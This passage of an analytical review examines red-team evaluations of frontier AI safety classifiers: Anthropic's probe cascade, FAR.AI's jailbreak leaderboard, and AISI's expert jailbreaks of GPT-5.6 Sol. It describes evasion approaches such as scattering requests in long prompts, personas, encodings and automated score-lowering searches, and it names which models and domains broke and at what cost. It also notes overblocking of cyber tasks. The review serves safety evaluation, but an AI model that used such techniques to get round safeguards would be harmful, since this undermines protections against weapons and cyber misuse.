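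Anthropic's probe also uses smoothed scores, so it should not have the averaging problem. But the static test of 7,000 exchanges cut every conversation off at 20,000 tokens, which leaves out the longest prompts. An attacker who wants to scatter a request among innocent text would naturally use a long prompt.

### The finished system

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's, and blocks the answer if the result passes a cutoff. A low score from the classifier therefore doesn't automatically clear an exchange that the probe flagged.

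For the other 94.5% of traffic, the probe is the only safeguard outside the model. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the Haiku classifier, even if a language model reading the text would easily spot it. Google's results suggest that an attacker might start with stories.

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the older design, which the researchers call the last generation.

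| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

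The savings are large and plausible. Anthropic reports an added cost of roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the guard that Sharma and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 is expensive to run, so the Haiku classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system scored in the background. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the redesign, since the newer version of the old design in the table already refused only 0.073%. The production system refuses about 40% more traffic than the cascade it replaced. These rates count every refusal, including any correct ones, so the benign refusal rate should be slightly lower.

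The average again does not show who gets blocked. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but they give no figure. The older guard flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level benchmark, and without a similar measurement for the new system, readers cannot tell whether it flags fewer.

### How certain is the ranking?

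Constitutional Classifiers++ describes the production system as the most robust of the four. Its measured vulnerability rate is the lowest, at about a quarter of the previous generation's. But that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and a second would have made it higher than the cascade's.

The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts by assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, which makes the counts Poisson-distributed. The last generation's interval runs from 0.010 to 0.032 and the production system's from 0.0001 to 0.028, so most of the first lies inside the second. The production system could be about as easy to break as the last generation or a hundred times harder.

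Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct test is better. Attackers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities across the two systems, and 22% of the attempts were on the production system. If both systems were equally hard to break, the production system would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The equivalent figure for the exchange classifier is about 25%. Neither result is strong evidence that the new system is better.

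The evidence is somewhat stronger for the three redesigned systems taken together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If nothing had improved, a split at least this uneven in their favour would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. So there is reasonable evidence that classifiers reading both sides of a conversation are harder to beat, but very little evidence about which of the three is best.

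More testing could have shown whether the production system was more robust. If it had received 695,000 attempts and attackers had kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four. If the two systems were equally robust, a split of 13 to 4 vulnerabilities or wider in the production system's favour would happen only about 2.5% of the time.

These calculations are too generous because they assume that the campaigns differed only in the safeguards tested. The models differed too. The last-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4, and the production system protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since earlier work found that the classifiers contribute most of the robustness. That is plausible, but a more capable model may also be better at following a request in a complicated disguise.

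Before testing the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, with a bonus of about 5% for each answer that reached 75% of an unguarded model's detail. They increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants received sample questions with grading rubrics and could send queries without using up credits.

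Some of these changes probably made the later systems look weaker, since better-informed and better-paid attackers should find more successful attacks. Others could make them look stronger. People who send queries for free may send more of them for each success, which lowers the success rate per thousand queries even if the system is no better. Someone with an attack that answers six questions also has less reason to report it if the reward has fallen. It is hard to say which effects were larger.

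Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any other system. This is a weak argument, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be much faster than a typical one, and the production system had only one discovery. Discoveries on the cascade took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the production system's 30.

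### Universal jailbreaks outside the bounty

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, not even one that elicited only half the detail. A rule of thumb is that if T hours pass without a success, finding one takes more than about T/3 hours on average, so similar attackers would need an average of more than about 580 hours.

A similar calculation makes the improvement look less certain. In 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, attackers found four jailbreaks that got all eight questions answered. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time.

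The result also depends on what counts as universal. Cunningham and colleagues quote a definition of a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions in a domain, but their headline result counts only attacks that drew answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system drew answers to at least six, a clear majority.

In the bounty, no single attack on the cascade produced answers to every question that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But expert attackers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding, reported in a footnote, is more important than any of the calculations above. The paper does not say who these attackers were, how many jailbreaks they found or how long they took. It thanks the British and American government institutes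 for AI security and FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system, without saying which versions.

Paid participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts, with up to $35,000 offered for each success, but missed attacks that a determined expert could find. The bounty measures how well the cascade holds up against people who enter bounties, and a well-resourced attacker is likely to be more like the experts. Automation probably matters a great deal, because a program can try thousands of small changes to a prompt and keep those that lower the classifier's score, which is tedious by hand.

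The production system resembles the cascade in most respects. Both read the prompt and answer together and send suspicious exchanges to a second stage built on Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic trained both on examples from written rules. The probe is new and may well block some of the experts' attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues report no expert attack on the production system comparable to the one in the footnote, so we can infer little about what those experts would find from the lack of a universal jailbreak in its bounty. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" for the final system, and did not mention the experts' attack on its predecessor.

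### The ability a model loses under attack

A jailbreak that gets past a safeguard can still be of little use to an attacker. The model uses some of its capacity to piece together a scattered request and disguise its response, so its answers get worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this decline on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer.

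| Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond | Accuracy | Share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal questions | 74.2% | – |
| Under one attack | 32.3% | 56% |
| Under the other attack | 49% | 34% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Under the more damaging attack, Opus 4 did only slightly better than that.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss and defined it as the share of an unguarded model's usefulness that disappears once a jailbreak has succeeded. The researchers instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke it and graded its answers. They counted only attempts in which the model answered, so the tax measures how good the answers are, not how often the attack works.

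Cunningham and colleagues advise against counting the tax as an extra layer of defense, because the loss in chemistry ability varied so much between two fairly similar attacks. If every attack that beats the guard also made the model much worse at chemistry, an attacker would get less from a jailbreak than the success rate implies. But attackers want good answers, so they have every reason to keep looking for an attack that weakens the model less. Neither of the two attacks used the kind of disguise that makes sense only alongside the prompt, so the figures don't show how much that kind would weaken the model.

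Later work supports their caution. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of harmless biology questions. The performance of the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, fell 33.1% on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it had the most time to reason. Jailbreaks therefore reduce performance less as models become more capable and more worth attacking.

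Some of the loss remained on reasoning-heavy tasks, and it seemed substantial in a preliminary test of the model as an agent. Such tasks may be closer to what a real attacker needs than multiple-choice biology questions. But the paper cites an attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking as evidence that the strongest attackers can already bypass deployed safeguards with almost no loss of the model's ability. It concludes that developers should not assume a jailbroken model is less dangerous unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

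## Outside tests of deployed safeguards in 2026

Developers designed most of the tests described so far. Each chose its own questions, attackers and threshold, so the results can't show whether one company's safeguards are stronger than another's. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI publishes the results as a leaderboard, alongside a Minimal Standard that sets out attacks a frontier model should withstand.

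The standard is deliberately low. It covers easy-to-find attacks that several companies' products already defend against, so a model that fails lacks protection its competitors have. A model can pass and still be easy to break in some other way.

### 1,500 attacks from public techniques

Of the 67 techniques, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own. The other 44 modify a core strategy. They include personas, appeals to false authority, encodings and scripted follow-up messages.

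Most of the techniques come from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The researchers wrote a new, general version of each idea and rarely copied a published prompt, because they expected companies to have patched the widely circulated ones. The leaderboard therefore tests how well a safeguard detects known techniques in new wording and combinations, which training on variants should improve.

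A program assembled 1,000 attacks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified 500 more. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly. The red-teamer picked additions that tend to work but did not tailor the attacks to any model or subject.

The attacks were tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. The threshold for a universal jailbreak was 75% of a domain's requests, so an attack that worked on only one kind could not qualify.

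Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model. Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They tested those on 24 new requests, kept the ones that succeeded on at least half, and ran only the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack that really works on 75% of requests would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so screening saves a lot of money and discards few effective attacks.

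### Two models held and two did not

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The expert reused a small set of effective techniques throughout, so the 448 jailbreaks of Grok reflect fewer than 448 separate weaknesses.

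The expert mostly exploited weak points that random search had also found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the expert and random sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore have found the weak domains with a cheap random search, without hiring an expert.

Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without a jailbreak. The table below shows the share of these that each company's API blocked before the model began to answer, averaged over the two kinds of request. It also shows the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first success.

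| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100%, none found | 90%, none found | 99%, none found | 82%, none found |
| Cyber | 100%, none found | 88%, none found | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |
| Chemical | 100%, none found | 1%, none found | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, none found | 11%, none found | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
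| Explosives | 100%, none found | 8%, none found | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |

Biology is the only domain where all four companies blocked most plain requests up front, and the only one where random search broke none of the models. This suggests that Google and xAI have built a filter for biology but few similar filters for other domains. Other safeguards can also stop attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol let through nearly all the plain chemical requests at that early stage and still withstood every chemical attack, so its protection must come from refusal training or from checks during the answer. OpenAI describes one such check, in which classifiers read the model's activations and pause a suspicious answer while another system examines it.

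The leaderboard doesn't include a refusal rate for benign requests, and both models that held up against the attacks were cautious, at least about cybersecurity. Fable 5 overblocks some cyber tasks. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models and can get in the way of legitimate users. Outsiders can't tell how much of the two models' advantage comes from recognizing attacks better and how much from a lower threshold for blocking.

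### What the grader missed

An automated grader scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. FAR.AI's red team checked the grader against 600 answers they had labelled by hand. The grader counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

This miss rate matters because an attack must score 75% to qualify. If the misses fell equally on all attacks, one that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of real jailbreaks, the same attack would score about 67% and not qualify. Hundreds of attacks qualified, including ten for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the grader presumably misses fewer answers when an attack is very effective. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and the lack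 of biological jailbreaks is less reassuring than it looks.

For the stronger companies, the sample contained too few successes to estimate a miss rate. It included 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as jailbreaks that the grader had missed, but reviewers who did not know the earlier verdicts rejected all five. The review covered only answers on which the grader and the labeller had disagreed, so it could reduce the number of apparent grading errors but not increase it.

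### What zero means

Suppose that a share p of the attacks the program can generate are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The chance that 1,000 independent draws include none of them is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If about 0.3% of the variants were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 variants chosen at random would all fail about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of universal jailbreaks is therefore about 0.3%. The program can generate more than 10⁸ variants, so about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result.

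The draws weren't strictly independent, because the program spread them evenly over the core strategies. The bound still holds for the average across strategies, but it is much looser for any single strategy. Each strategy got only about 43 random attacks, and 43 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 7%, so the search might well have missed a strategy that produces universal jailbreaks at that rate.

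The expert's 500 failures on Fable 5 are probably stronger evidence of its robustness than the 1,000 random ones. The formula doesn't apply to them directly, since a person chose the attacks, but the expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. If 0.1% of random attacks worked on Fable 5, 1,000 random attempts would all fail 37% of the time. With the same advantage as on the other two models, the expert would find between six and 13 successful attacks on average in 500 attempts, and finding none would be very unlikely. However, an expert's experience may help less against a well-defended model, which would weaken this argument.

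These bounds apply only to the techniques on the list. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches because running them for thousands of attacks would cost too much. They name Boundary Point Jailbreaking as one excluded method. The AI Security Institute had announced it in February 2026 as an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best defended systems. The leaderboard therefore omits some documented attacks as well as those nobody has invented yet. Despite Fable 5's zero, Anthropic added a classifier that same month in response to a reported bypass of its safeguards.

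The test may also become easier to pass. Timm and colleagues note that their generator could produce millions of attacks as data for developing safeguards, and frontier developers can request the unredacted version of the study. A developer that trains on these variants should do better on the next edition, and its safeguards may also improve. But only tests using techniques from outside the generator could show whether the training had widened coverage beyond the list. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should help.

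### What the price measures

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so all 1,000 attacks cost about $3,700. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for cyber alone.

If many of the jailbreaks found are near copies, the average overstates how easily someone would find a first one. Timm and colleagues therefore discounted near copies for the estimates in the table of domains and required about 100 test requests to confirm a success. By that method, a cyber jailbreak on Grok costs $206, the most of the four domains in which random search succeeded, although cyber has the lowest simple average. Grok is easier to break than Gemini by either method, so the order of the models is more reliable than the order of the domains.

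The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, not a measured price. It is the same for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing. It also stays the same for an attacker who skips the cheap screening, even though skipping it makes the other estimates five to 11 times higher. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

The announcement says that an attacker would probably have to spend over $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak "in this way", but that estimate applies only to random search with FAR.AI's tools. A skilled person might find one for much less. If an expert charged $200 an hour and needed six hours, the jailbreak would cost $1,200.

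### Expert jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI needed six hours to jailbreak the OpenAI model before GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak.

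AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before its launch on 9 July 2026. After each round, OpenAI tried to fix what AISI had found, but every round still produced universal cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that some of them worked for long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity, so an attacker could have used nearly all of the model's ability.

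AISI's testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the classifiers' labels and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. Ordinary attackers would have to guess at all of this from whether the model answered.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones, which suggests the fixes stopped particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. However, OpenAI has published no test of how far each fix generalised.

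By OpenAI's own figures, cyber seems harder to guard than biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. An attacker would gain little from occasional misses in a cyberattack that takes dozens of exchanges, but a universal jailbreak would probably get past the monitor repeatedly.

### Why both results can be true

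FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after AISI had found them in every round of its testing. The two groups sampled very different attacks.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The released model, in the week of 13 July | Versions before launch, which OpenAI kept changing |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | Attacks that experts developed over several rounds with this system |
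| Information about the safeguards | Only what an API customer sees | Policy wording, monitor's reasoning and classifier labels |
| Form of the task | One message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups | Included long agent tasks |
| Threshold for universal | At least 75% of 72 requests in a domain | Not published |
| Result | None in any of five domains | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

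The results would conflict only if AISI's attacks were among the variants FAR.AI could generate and still worked after OpenAI's fixes. Nothing published suggests that either condition holds. FAR.AI attacked a repaired system with techniques that OpenAI could have prepared for, while AISI could study the safeguards and look for gaps.

*Rainbow Teaming* tested a much smaller model and found a similar gap between held-out attacks and a new search. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards seem to cover known techniques and their combinations well, but they seem much weaker against attacks that an informed expert can devise in an afternoon.

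It is unclear how much of AISI's success came from skill and how much from access. Giving the same experts ordinary accounts on the released model would help separate the two. Running an adaptive search on that model would also show how much FAR.AI's result of zero depends on using a fixed set of attacks.

### Is it getting harder to find a universal jailbreak?

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 it compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that jailbreaking the later one for biological misuse took 40 times as long. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

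This is a large improvement, but it comes from one pair of systems and one kind of misuse. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Davies said some providers' models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others took five hours, and he attributed the gains to the effort companies had invested. If so, the average model may not be improving much with time. For example, random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

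The later cyber results aren't directly comparable with this series because they concern a different domain, so six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that times levelled off after the 40-fold rise. The attackers also change from one test to the next. OpenAI says many outside red-teamers build up their knowledge and techniques over successive launches. If AISI's experts have done the same, equal times on two models would mean that the newer model's safeguards were stronger.

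Automation makes expert hours even harder to interpret. Once AISI has built a program that searches for universal jailbreaks, its next attack may take very little human time but many queries. A fair comparison over time would also have to report queries and computing costs.

In September 2026, AISI published a further test of an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The test measured how often the model itself carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, not whether a user could get past its safeguards, so it adds nothing to the series.

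### Who can publish the results

Independent researchers who find a jailbreak often struggle to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reporting channels that differ from company to company, non-disclosure agreements that stop researchers from publishing, and companies with an incentive to play down the findings. Testing for harmful outputs can also violate a company's usage policy. As a result, many findings never become public, and outsiders have no good way to check the ones that do.

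Established testers depend on the companies too. Gleave, one of the researchers behind the leaderboard, leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. There is no sign that this affected the ranking, but the public version omits details of the successful attacks, so only people with the unredacted version could try to reproduce them.

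The published findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards come from OpenAI's system card. They are credible because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate findings unfavourable to itself. But the card leaves out how many jailbreaks AISI found in each round and how long each took to find. Those figures would show whether OpenAI's fixes had made the next jailbreak harder to find.
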